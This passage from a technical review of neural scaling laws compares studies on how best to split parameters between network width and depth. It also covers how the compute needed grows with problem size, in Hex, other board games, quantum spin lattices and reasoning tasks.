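$$\frac{\gamma}{w^{\mu}}\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{d-d_{\text{crit}}}{d_{\text{crit}}}\right), \qquad d_{\text{crit}} \propto w^{0.44} .$$

The penalty starts at a greater depth in wider networks. A direct test would compare the same two depths at several widths, but 512 is the only width with both 16-layer and 24-layer networks.

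The rise is also small for an experiment that trained each network only once. Among the 2-layer networks, widening from 1,024 to 1,536 channels raised the loss by 0.016, even though nobody suggests that extra width is harmful. The fitted formula has a typical error of 0.113 nats, more than three times the rise at 24 layers.

### Checking additivity in the same experiment

The smaller networks include a full grid of three depths and four widths, which allows a check that Fahim and Karim did not report. The losses were:

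| Layers | Width 256 | Width 512 | Width 1,024 | Width 1,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.332 | 3.945 | 3.542 | 3.558 |
| 8 | 4.039 | 3.543 | 3.406 | 3.100 |
| 16 | 3.929 | 3.435 | 3.128 | 3.049 |

Going from 2 to 16 layers lowers the loss by 0.40, 0.51, 0.41 and 0.51 at the four widths, with no clear trend. Starting from the smallest network, increasing depth alone lowers the loss by 0.40, and increasing width alone lowers it by 0.77. Adding these gains predicts a loss of 3.16 for the largest network, but the actual loss is 3.05. The joint gain is about 9 percent larger than the sum, though the unevenness of the grid suggests that noise or tuning could account for much of the difference. Up to 16 layers, separate measurements of width and depth predict the joint result fairly well.

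The additive formula does worse for very deep networks. At about a billion parameters, the results were:

| Layers | 12 | 24 | 48 | 64 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 2,560 | 1,792 | 1,280 | 1,152 | 1,024 |
| Loss | 2.847 | 2.821 | 2.839 | 2.897 | 2.978 |

A sum of inverse-width and inverse-depth terms, fitted exactly to the first three losses, predicts that the loss will rise by about 0.03 from 48 to 80 layers, but the measured rise was 0.14. The reduction in width can't explain a rise this large, so either depth and width interact or the deepest networks trained badly.

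### Exponents without a measurement behind them

*The Depth Delusion* derives its headline exponents, 0.34 for the growth of width with compute and 0.12 for depth, rather than measuring them. The derivation uses a loss that depends only on the total number of parameters and the amount of data. With such a loss, every shape of a given size does equally well, so the derivation can't show which shape is best. Putting the paper's constants into its final formula also gives about 0.28 for both width and depth. In the experiments, the best network had 24 layers and a width of 1,792 at a billion parameters, and 40 layers and a width of 2,432 at 3 billion. Depth therefore grew faster than width, although the experiments compared only a coarse set of shapes.

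The exponent of 0.44 has more direct support, at least as a description of gradients, which determine how each layer's weights change during training. Gradients weaken as they pass back from the last layer to the first. After 1,000 training steps, Fahim and Karim measured how many layers it took for the gradient to fall to about a third, and this number grew as $w^{0.44}$ between widths of 256 and 1,536. But their fit gives about 32 layers at a width of 512, where 16 layers had the lowest loss. For practical use they switch to a logarithmic rule, which fits the gradient data much less well. It sets the critical depth at 19 layers for a width of 2,432, less than half the depth of their best 3-billion-parameter network.

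### Learning rates that favour one shape

*The Depth Delusion* used the same peak learning rate for all 30 of its networks. This could explain much of the trouble it found with depth, because the best learning rate and the best size for the initial random weights both depend on a network's width and depth.

Width is the simpler case. Common optimisers change each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step. A unit in a layer adds up contributions from $w$ inputs, and the changes to its weights tend to push its output in the same direction, so the output moves by an amount proportional to the learning rate times $w$. Doubling the width without halving the learning rate therefore doubles the effect of each step. In 2021, Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues developed the maximal update parameterisation, or muP, which makes the learning rate of these layers proportional to $1/w$ and also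 shrinks the initial weights. Settings that work for a narrow network then work for a wide one.

Depth causes a similar problem because each block adds its output to a running total, and more blocks add more. Dey and colleagues studied rules that scale down each block's contribution:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + d^{-\alpha} F_\ell(h_\ell).$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the running total before block $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is what the block computes. muP has no such factor. Earlier researchers disagreed about whether $\alpha$ should be 0.5 or 1, and some argued that no choice would let settings carry over between depths. The learning rate must be proportional to $1/\sqrt{d}$ for $\alpha = 0.5$ and independent of depth for $\alpha = 1$.

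The argument for $\alpha = 1$ concerns the effect of changing two weights in the same block together. This has a linear effect on the block's output and a smaller nonlinear one. The ratio of the nonlinear effect to the linear one is proportional to $d^{\alpha-1}$, where $d$ is depth. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a hundredfold increase in depth shrinks this ratio tenfold, so deep networks learn differently from shallow ones and need different settings. With $\alpha = 1$, the ratio stays the same. Dey and colleagues call this version CompleteP, and it also adjusts weight decay and several other settings. In tests from 2 to 128 layers, it was the only method whose best learning rate stayed the same.

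### How much of the depth penalty is bad tuning?

Dey and colleagues then compared shapes at three sizes, using settings tuned on 2-layer networks. At 1.5 billion parameters, the losses were:

| Method | 32 layers, width 1,984 | 179 layers, width 832 | Penalty for depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| muP | 2.302 | 2.386 | 0.084 |
| $\alpha = 0.5$ | 2.326 | 2.417 | 0.091 |
| CompleteP | 2.286 | 2.330 | 0.044 |

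CompleteP removed nearly half of the penalty. With it, a network with a width-to-depth ratio of 12 came within 1 percent of the best loss, whereas the lowest ratio to come that close with muP was 39. The 80-layer network in *The Depth Delusion* had a ratio of 13, and its loss was 5.6 percent above the best at its size. The two experiments differ in other ways, but both used SlimPajama text and networks of broadly similar size. Unsuitable settings are therefore a likely cause of much of the harm that Fahim and Karim attribute to depth itself.

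muP and CompleteP had the same best ratio of width to depth at every model size, so correcting the settings did not change which shape was best in these tests. Bad tuning did make very deep models look worse than they were. The best shape went from 16 layers and a width of 512 at 50 million parameters to 32 layers and a width of 1,984 at 1.5 billion. Width roughly quadrupled while depth doubled, which fits the direction Levine and colleagues predicted, though depth grew faster than the logarithm of width.

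The other studies controlled for tuning less fully. Kaplan and colleagues used a standard parameterisation, which adjusts for neither width nor depth. McLeish and colleagues made the learning rate proportional to $1/(w\sqrt{d})$ and started later layers with smaller weights. They checked this rule on four extreme shapes, though some wide models still had sudden jumps in loss. Dey and colleagues consider this rule an incomplete version of $\alpha = 0.5$ and say it led *Gemstones* to favour shallow models. But the conference version of *Gemstones* favours deep models at equal FLOPs, so if the rule did hold back its deep models, better settings would probably widen their lead.

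CompleteP also has limits as a control. All the settings came from 2-layer networks, so the comparison measures how well they carry over to deep ones. Tuning each shape separately would test shape more directly but take far more compute.

### A solvable model of width and depth

Theory might show which exponents to expect. In *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025) analysed a transformer simple enough to solve exactly. It is given examples that follow an unknown linear rule and has to predict the outputs for new inputs. Its attention is linear, without the usual nonlinear weighting of tokens, and each layer in effect performs one step of gradient descent on the examples.

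Whether depth helps depends on the variety of tasks. If the inputs have the same statistical structure in every task, the network can learn that structure during training, and one layer is enough when there are many examples. This solution fails when the structure changes. If every task has its own randomly rotated structure, the network has to learn a general procedure, and more layers help however many examples it sees. The loss then follows

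$$L \approx c_t\,t^{-\beta/(2+\beta)} + c_w\,w^{-\nu\beta} + c_d\,d^{-\beta} + c_P\,P^{-\nu\beta},$$

where $t$ is the number of training steps and $P$ the number of examples in each task. The constants $\beta$ and $\nu$ describe the data. A larger $\nu$ means that a few directions account for more of the variation in the inputs.

For the width and depth terms to shrink together, depth has to grow as $w^{\nu}$. In simulations, increasing only width or only depth lowered the loss to a floor set by the other dimension, while increasing both kept lowering it. The solvable model therefore gives a reason for the floors that the additive model assumes. It doesn't prove that gains add exactly, because Bordelon and colleagues derive each power law for the case where the other three resources are unlimited, and a real network has limits on several at once.

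*Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) objects that this theory leaves out the nonlinear attention used in practical language models. However, Bordelon and colleagues found that depth still helped in small experiments with nonlinear attention.

### Fixed exponents or exponents set by the data

Liu and Gore expect the same exponents for almost any data. They attribute the width term to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. The overlap causes errors that shrink as $1/w$. For depth, they rely on *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026), which found that loss falls as $1/d$ in language models, probably because many similar layers average out one another's errors. If both exponents are 1, width and depth should grow in equal proportion, and the data affects only the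 best ratio between them.

Existing model families are poorly suited to testing this. Pythia, a public family of language models, covers a narrow range of sizes. Li and colleagues' Farseer models keep width exactly proportional to depth, so no fit to them can separate the two terms.

### The gradient-superposition account

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, extend the idea of superposition from a single layer to the whole network. They measure how strongly a trained network's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs, and how much the responses to different inputs overlap:

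$$F = \left\lVert \mathbb{E}\!\left[J^{\top} J\right] \right\rVert ,$$

where $J$ is the matrix of sensitivities of each output to each input. Their hypothesis is that a good shape amplifies errors less and so has a smaller $F$. They prove a version of this for linear regression with noisy data. Fitting noise in directions that the training data barely covers produces large coefficients, which raise both $F$ and the prediction error by the same amount on average.

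They then trained 152 shapes at 12 sizes, from 0.3 to 50 million parameters. The correlation between loss and $F$ was at least 0.95 within each of the five largest sizes, but slightly negative at 1 and 1.6 million parameters. $F$ is only available after training, so a developer can't use it to choose a shape in advance. The correlation also doesn't show that lower amplification causes lower loss.

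The best depth in these experiments grew as the 0.46 power of the parameter count, which implies that width grew as the 0.27 power. These exponents come from a separate curve fitted to the losses. The gradient account doesn't predict them, so they are not evidence for it.

Sun and colleagues also compared ways of predicting the loss at a size left out of the fit. A formula with separate contributions from depth and width had a typical error of 0.072, close to the 0.070 of a more flexible formula in which the best depth changes with model size. The first formula led to better choices of shape, with losses averaging 0.0016 above the best, compared with 0.0060 for the more flexible one.

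### Where the exponents disagree

The theories and experiments are easiest to compare by how fast the best depth $d$ grows with width $w$. Bordelon and colleagues express this as the exponent $\nu$ in $d \propto w^{\nu}$.

| Source | Basis | $\nu$ |
|---|---|---|
| *The Depth Delusion* | Derived from an assumed loss | 0.35 |
| Dey and colleagues | Best shapes at 50 million and 1.5 billion parameters | 0.5 |
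| Liu and Gore | Theory with fixed exponents | 1 |
| Sun and colleagues | Fit to 152 shapes, up to 50 million parameters | 1.7 |

(The figure for Dey and colleagues is a calculation from their smallest and largest best shapes. SoViT's exponents for vision transformers correspond to about 2.)

The solvable model could fit any of these values by assuming different data, so it is hard to refute until someone measures $\nu$ in real text and predicts a shape from it. The best shape could plausibly depend on the kind of data, since McLeish and colleagues cite earlier work in which the best width-to-depth ratio for mathematics problems was only about 5. But the language models in the table all learned mainly from web text, so differences in data alone seem unlikely to explain a range from 0.5 to 1.7.

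Tuning doesn't explain the difference either. Sun and colleagues made no special adjustment for depth, which should have put deep networks at a disadvantage, yet their best network at 50 million parameters had 40 layers, compared with 16 for Dey and colleagues. Sun and colleagues' models processed text one byte at a time and had unusually small attention heads, and either difference might favour depth. Dey and colleagues' result seems the better guide for ordinary language models because it controls for tuning and includes models up to 30 times as large, although it rests on only three sizes.

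The disagreement hardly matters for moderate growth. If Liu and Gore's formula is right, a developer who starts from the best ratio but uses a $\nu$ of 0.5 or 1.7 instead of 1 would make the width and depth terms only 2 or 3 percent larger than necessary after tenfold growth in parameters. After thousandfold growth, they would be 17 to 26 percent larger. An error that matters at large scale is therefore hard to detect in experiments over a small range of sizes.

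*How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a study of networks for particle physics, found that the best width-to-depth ratio grew roughly as the square root of the parameter count. Since the parameter count is proportional to $dw^2$, increasing width at fixed depth gives the same growth, so the best rule in this case is close to scaling width alone. The paper suggests that this may be why earlier physicists saw smooth scaling laws when they varied only width. Their networks may have started with the wrong depth, but they stayed about equally far from the best ratio as they grew.

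## Scaling the problem along with the model

Developers add width, depth and training data to do better at a fixed task. Problem size, unlike image resolution, is part of the task itself, and increasing it usually worsens the score. It is therefore useful to know how much larger a model and how much more compute a larger problem requires.

The counterpart to question (b) here is whether the benefit of extra compute on a small problem carries over to a large one. If problem size and compute don't interact, a tenfold increase in compute improves the score by the same amount at every problem size, so experiments on small problems can replace ones that need more compute.

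### Hex on seven board sizes

For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Andy Jones trained about 200 networks to play Hex on boards from 3 to 9 cells on a side. He used AlphaZero, in which a network learns by playing against itself. Before each move, a tree search guided by the network looks ahead to find a better move than the network would choose alone, and the network learns from these moves.

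The networks ranged from one layer of one neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, and the length of training also varied. Larger boards had higher limits on network size and training compute. On the 3-by-3 board, the largest network had four layers of two neurons, and training used at most $10^{12}$ FLOPs. The 9-by-9 board allowed the largest networks and up to $10^{17}$ FLOPs. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of networks during training and had every pair of snapshots for the same board play 1,024 matches.

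Jones turned the match results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If one player's rating is $\Delta$ points above another's, its expected share of wins is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}} ,$$

so a lead of 400 points means winning about 91 percent of games. Only differences between ratings matter, so Jones was free to choose the zero point and set perfect play to zero on every board. The reference player was MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9. A rating of −500 therefore means 500 points short of perfect play, whatever the board.

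### Seven times the compute for each added row

For each board and each amount of training compute, Jones took the highest rating that any snapshot had reached. This compute frontier has the same shape on all seven boards. It is flat at the level of random play, then rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and flattens again at perfect play. With $b$ for the side of the board and $C$ for training FLOPs, the fitted formula is

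$$\text{incline} = 510\,\log_{10} C - 430\,b - 4400, \qquad \text{plateau} = 570 - 270\,b .$$

The rating equals the incline, except that it can't go below the plateau or above zero. Putting some values into the formula gives these ratings:

| Board side | $10^{12}$ FLOPs | $10^{13}$ | $10^{14}$ | $10^{15}$ | $10^{16}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −430 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | −1,290 | −780 | −270 | 0 | 0 |
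| 9 | −1,860 | −1,640 | −1,130 | −620 | −110 |

Perfect play begins where the incline reaches zero, at $\log_{10} C = (4400 + 430\,b)/510$. Each added row raises this value by 430/510, or about 0.84, so the compute needed for perfect play grows by a factor of $10^{0.84}$, or about seven. Going from a 3 by 3 board to a 9 by 9 board adds six rows and multiplies the compute by about 115,000.

The formula has no term that multiplies board size by log compute, so while a network is on the incline, ten times the compute adds 510 Elo points on any board. Board size and compute interact only because of the two flat parts. For example, going from $10^{13}$ to $10^{14}$ FLOPs adds 510 points on the 9-by-9 board but nothing on the 5-by-5 board, where play is already perfect. The formula assumes that the incline has the same slope on every board, and this assumption describes seven boards well.

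Two of the paper's other figures don't follow from its coefficients. Jones writes that the compute needed to improve on random play grows fourfold with each row. But the incline meets the plateau at $\log_{10} C = (4970 + 160\,b)/510$, which implies a factor of $10^{160/510}$, or about 2. Jones also writes that the gap between random and perfect play grows by 500 points per row, while the coefficients give 270. The figure of 270 is more plausible, because it puts the gap on the 9-by-9 board at 1,860 points, close to the 2,000 or so that Jones gives elsewhere.

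The sevenfold figure follows from the coefficients, but these depend on how the networks are rated. Jones repeated the ratings using only matches against a single top player, in case the mix of opponents had distorted them. The coefficients became 600 for compute and −590 for board size, so each added row would require 9.6 times the compute. Six added rows would require about 800,000 times the compute, instead of 115,000 times.

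### Predicting large boards from small ones

Jones also fitted the formula to the smaller boards alone and used it to predict the frontiers on larger ones. The prediction error was small from the start and fell exponentially as the fit included more boards. Some of that improvement is expected, because each added board also brings the fit closer in size to the board being predicted. The test stops at 9 by 9, the largest board on which MoHex can play perfectly. It still extrapolates to harder problems, and the compute needed for perfect play grows about sevenfold with each increase in board size.

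Each frontier shows the best results found by varying width, depth and training length together. A single network follows an S-shaped curve as it trains and then levels off, often well below perfect play, so a frontier made by training one network for longer would bend away from the straight line. The Hex results therefore support prediction across problem sizes when all three are chosen together at each size, but they don't show that a developer could make the same predictions by only widening one network or training it for longer.

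Compute spent during play can also be scaled. On the 9-by-9 board, Jones varied the size of the search before each move and found that with ten times more training compute, a model needed only about one-fifteenth as much search to reach the same rating. This trade-off held until the search was down to a single position.

### Different games, similar exponents

A player's Elo rating is $400 \log_{10} \gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the player's strength, defined so that its chance of beating an opponent is its share of their combined strength. If the rating rises by $c$ points for every tenfold increase in compute $C$, strength therefore grows as $C^{c/400}$, as Neumann and Gros (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*. They trained AlphaZero networks of fixed depth, with widths from 4 to 256, on Connect Four and Pentago, and added a third game, Oware, in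 an appendix.

| Exponent | Connect Four | Pentago | Oware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength against parameters, with ample training | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Strength against compute, at the best size | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Best parameter count against compute | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.49 |

Connect Four offers at most 7 moves at a time and Pentago up to 288, yet their scaling exponents are almost identical. This suggests that a harder game may need more compute without changing how quickly performance improves with compute. But the comparison is between different games rather than several sizes of one game, and the Oware networks were still improving when training stopped.

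Jones's slope of 510 points corresponds to an exponent of about 1.3. With ten times an opponent's compute, a Hex network should win about 95 percent of games, compared with 78 percent in Connect Four. Neumann and Gros don't know why, but they suggest that the games may differ in kind, or that increasing depth along with width helped Jones. The second explanation would be notable evidence for joint scaling, but other explanations are possible. Jones tuned AlphaZero heavily for small networks, while Neumann and Gros mostly kept default settings. Jones also found that two layers of 512 neurons were enough for perfect play on the 9-by-9 board, so great depth wasn't essential on that board.

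### Games where larger networks play worse

In Oware, the largest networks played worse than medium-sized ones. Neumann and Gros (2024) investigated this in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* and found the same pattern in Checkers, where ratings rose steadily with network size and then fell. The networks had not reached perfect play, since Oware networks trained with other settings achieved higher ratings.

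The explanation starts with how often each board position occurs. In Connect Four and Pentago, a position's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, and networks learn the most common positions best. These are mostly openings, since games begin alike and then diverge. In Oware and Checkers, captures empty the board, so many games end in the same few positions, which become common too. Larger Oware networks predicted the endings better and the openings worse. The largest one improved on openings early in training and later lost some of that skill. The loss on openings outweighs the gain on endings, because a short search can solve most endings without the network.

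The cause remains uncertain, since removing late positions from the training data did not solve the problem. But the reversal shows that a straight line fitted to small networks can fail without warning. In Hex, as in Connect Four and Pentago, players only add pieces, so Hex may be an unusually favourable game for extrapolation. Jones also cautioned that the smooth results might be specific to Hex and its simple rules.

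### Larger lattices in quantum physics

The closest recent counterpart to the Hex study is in physics. Rende, Sinibaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Neural-Network Quantum States*, trained transformers to approximate the lowest-energy state of a grid of interacting quantum spins. They varied the grid from 12 by 12 to 20 by 20 sites and the network from 2 to 8 layers. Their measure of error, the V-score, is zero for the exact answer and already adjusts for the number of sites. They fitted

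$$V = A\,C^{-\alpha}\,n^{\beta},$$

where $n$ is the number of sites. In logarithms this is a sum, like the incline in Hex. One pair of exponents brought the results for all grid sizes onto a single line, which would have been impossible if the benefit of compute had changed much with grid size.

The two exponents were also nearly equal, so the compute needed for a given V-score grows in proportion to the number of sites. Going from 12 by 12 to 20 by 20 takes about 2.8 times the compute, a smaller increase than a single extra row requires in Hex. The extra compute needed for a larger problem evidently depends on the problem, even when the benefit of compute is the same at every size.

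Changing the kind of problem did change the exponent. Rende and colleagues compared four arrangements of spins, some of them "frustrated", meaning that the interactions between spins can't all be satisfied at once. The compute exponent was 1.29 for the unfrustrated square grid and 0.86, 0.54 and 0.40 for the others. Ten times the compute divides the error by about 20 in the easiest case and by 2.5 in the hardest.

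The main runs varied only the network's depth, and adding layers stopped helping after about 12. Using smaller patches of the grid and building the grid's symmetry into the network reduced the error much further. By extrapolation, depth alone would have needed about 40 layers to match this, far beyond that limit. Rende and colleagues suspect that the training procedure caused the limit, since taking more samples did not remove it.

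Knitter, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Scaling Laws for Neural Quantum States in Quantum Chemistry*, also fitted scaling laws that include problem size. But the best balance between model size and training time depended strongly on the type of network and the error measure.

### How much model a larger reasoning problem needs

Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, tested models of different sizes on problems of different sizes. The five language models had 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and each was given four simple tasks, such as adding a list of numbers or checking whether brackets match. The lists had between 2 and 500 items.

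For each model, the success rate fell exponentially with list length towards a floor. If $p$ is the remaining share of the success rate above that floor, then

$$p = e^{-n/\nu}, \qquad \nu \propto N^{0.69} \text{ for addition},$$

where $n$ is the length of the list and $N$ the number of parameters. The characteristic length $\nu$ rose from about 26 numbers for the smallest model to 364 for the largest. Handling a list twice as long therefore takes about 2.7 times the parameters. On the other three tasks, too, $\nu$ grew more slowly than model size.

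Whether this counts as an interaction depends on the scale of measurement. A hundred extra numbers reduce $p$ by 98 percent for the smallest model and 24 percent for the largest, so model size greatly changes the effect of problem size on $p$. But the logarithm of $n/\nu$ is the sum of a term for model size and a term for problem size, so the two do not interact on that scale. The experiment tested finished models rather than training models on each list length, so it measures how well existing skills extend to longer problems. The largest model came from a different family of base models, which may affect the exponent.

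Training from scratch gives a more direct estimate of the size required. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, generated artificial networks of facts, trained language models on some of them and tested whether the models could infer missing ones. For example, a model trained on two father-and-child facts might infer who someone's grandfather is. They measured each network's complexity by how much information a random walk through it produces.

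The size of the smallest model that reached the best result grew linearly with this measure, by about 124 parameters per extra bit. The linear fit explained 85 percent of the variation and came close to the best size for a real database with about 310,000 facts. Adding more entities, types of relation or facts increased the model size needed, but adding more logical rules hardly did, so the size needed depends on how the problem grows. Models larger than necessary did not do better, and some overfitted after long training.

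### When the exponents change with the problem

In Hex and in the quantum experiments, results from small problems carry over because the slope against compute stays the same. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found a case where slopes change. They trained small transformers to predict the next step of a random walk on a graph, a set of nodes joined by links. They could make the problem larger by adding nodes. In a separate series, they made it more like natural language, starting with sequences that reproduce only how often one token follows another in English text. The average exponents were:

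| Training sequences | Model size | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Random graph, 1,000 nodes | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Random graph, 8,000 nodes | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Random graph, 50,000 nodes | 2.44 | 1.36 |
| Token pairs from English | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text generated by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text generated by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| English text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

On the 1,000-node graph, doubling the parameters removes about 37 percent of the loss that a larger model could remove, compared with about 51 percent on the 8,000-node graph. Extrapolating from the smaller graph would therefore underestimate how much a larger model helps on the 8,000-node graph.

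The largest graph is a less reliable comparison, because it has about 40 links per node and the other two have 5 to 7. Barkeshli and colleagues also warn that the exponents are sensitive to the range of data used in the fit. Even so, adding nodes and adding linguistic structure seem to move the model-size exponent in opposite directions, so making a problem harder has no single effect. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports that, with 10,000 attempts per question, the compute exponent was about 0.58 on MATH and 0.38 on GSM8K, an easier set of mathematics problems. In the quantum experiments, by contrast, the harder problems had the smaller exponents.

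These results are hard to reconcile with the fixed exponents that Liu and Gore expect. The four language-related rows in the table come from two-layer transformers with the same vocabulary and training method, but the model-size exponent halves between the first and the last. Liu and Gore could reply that their claim concerns large language models and that token pairs are too simple to test it. The data exponent does change less, and the two versions of transformer-generated text give nearly the same results as English.

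Training choices can also change an exponent. On English text, Barkeshli and colleagues found a model-size exponent of about 0.50 with the muP settings and 0.35 with standard ones, though the two experiments also used different batch sizes and lengths of text. If the exponent differs between a small problem and a large one, the difference may come partly from settings that suit one problem better than the other. Measuring the exponent on at least two problem sizes, with the settings tuned for each, would show whether it is stable enough to extrapolate.
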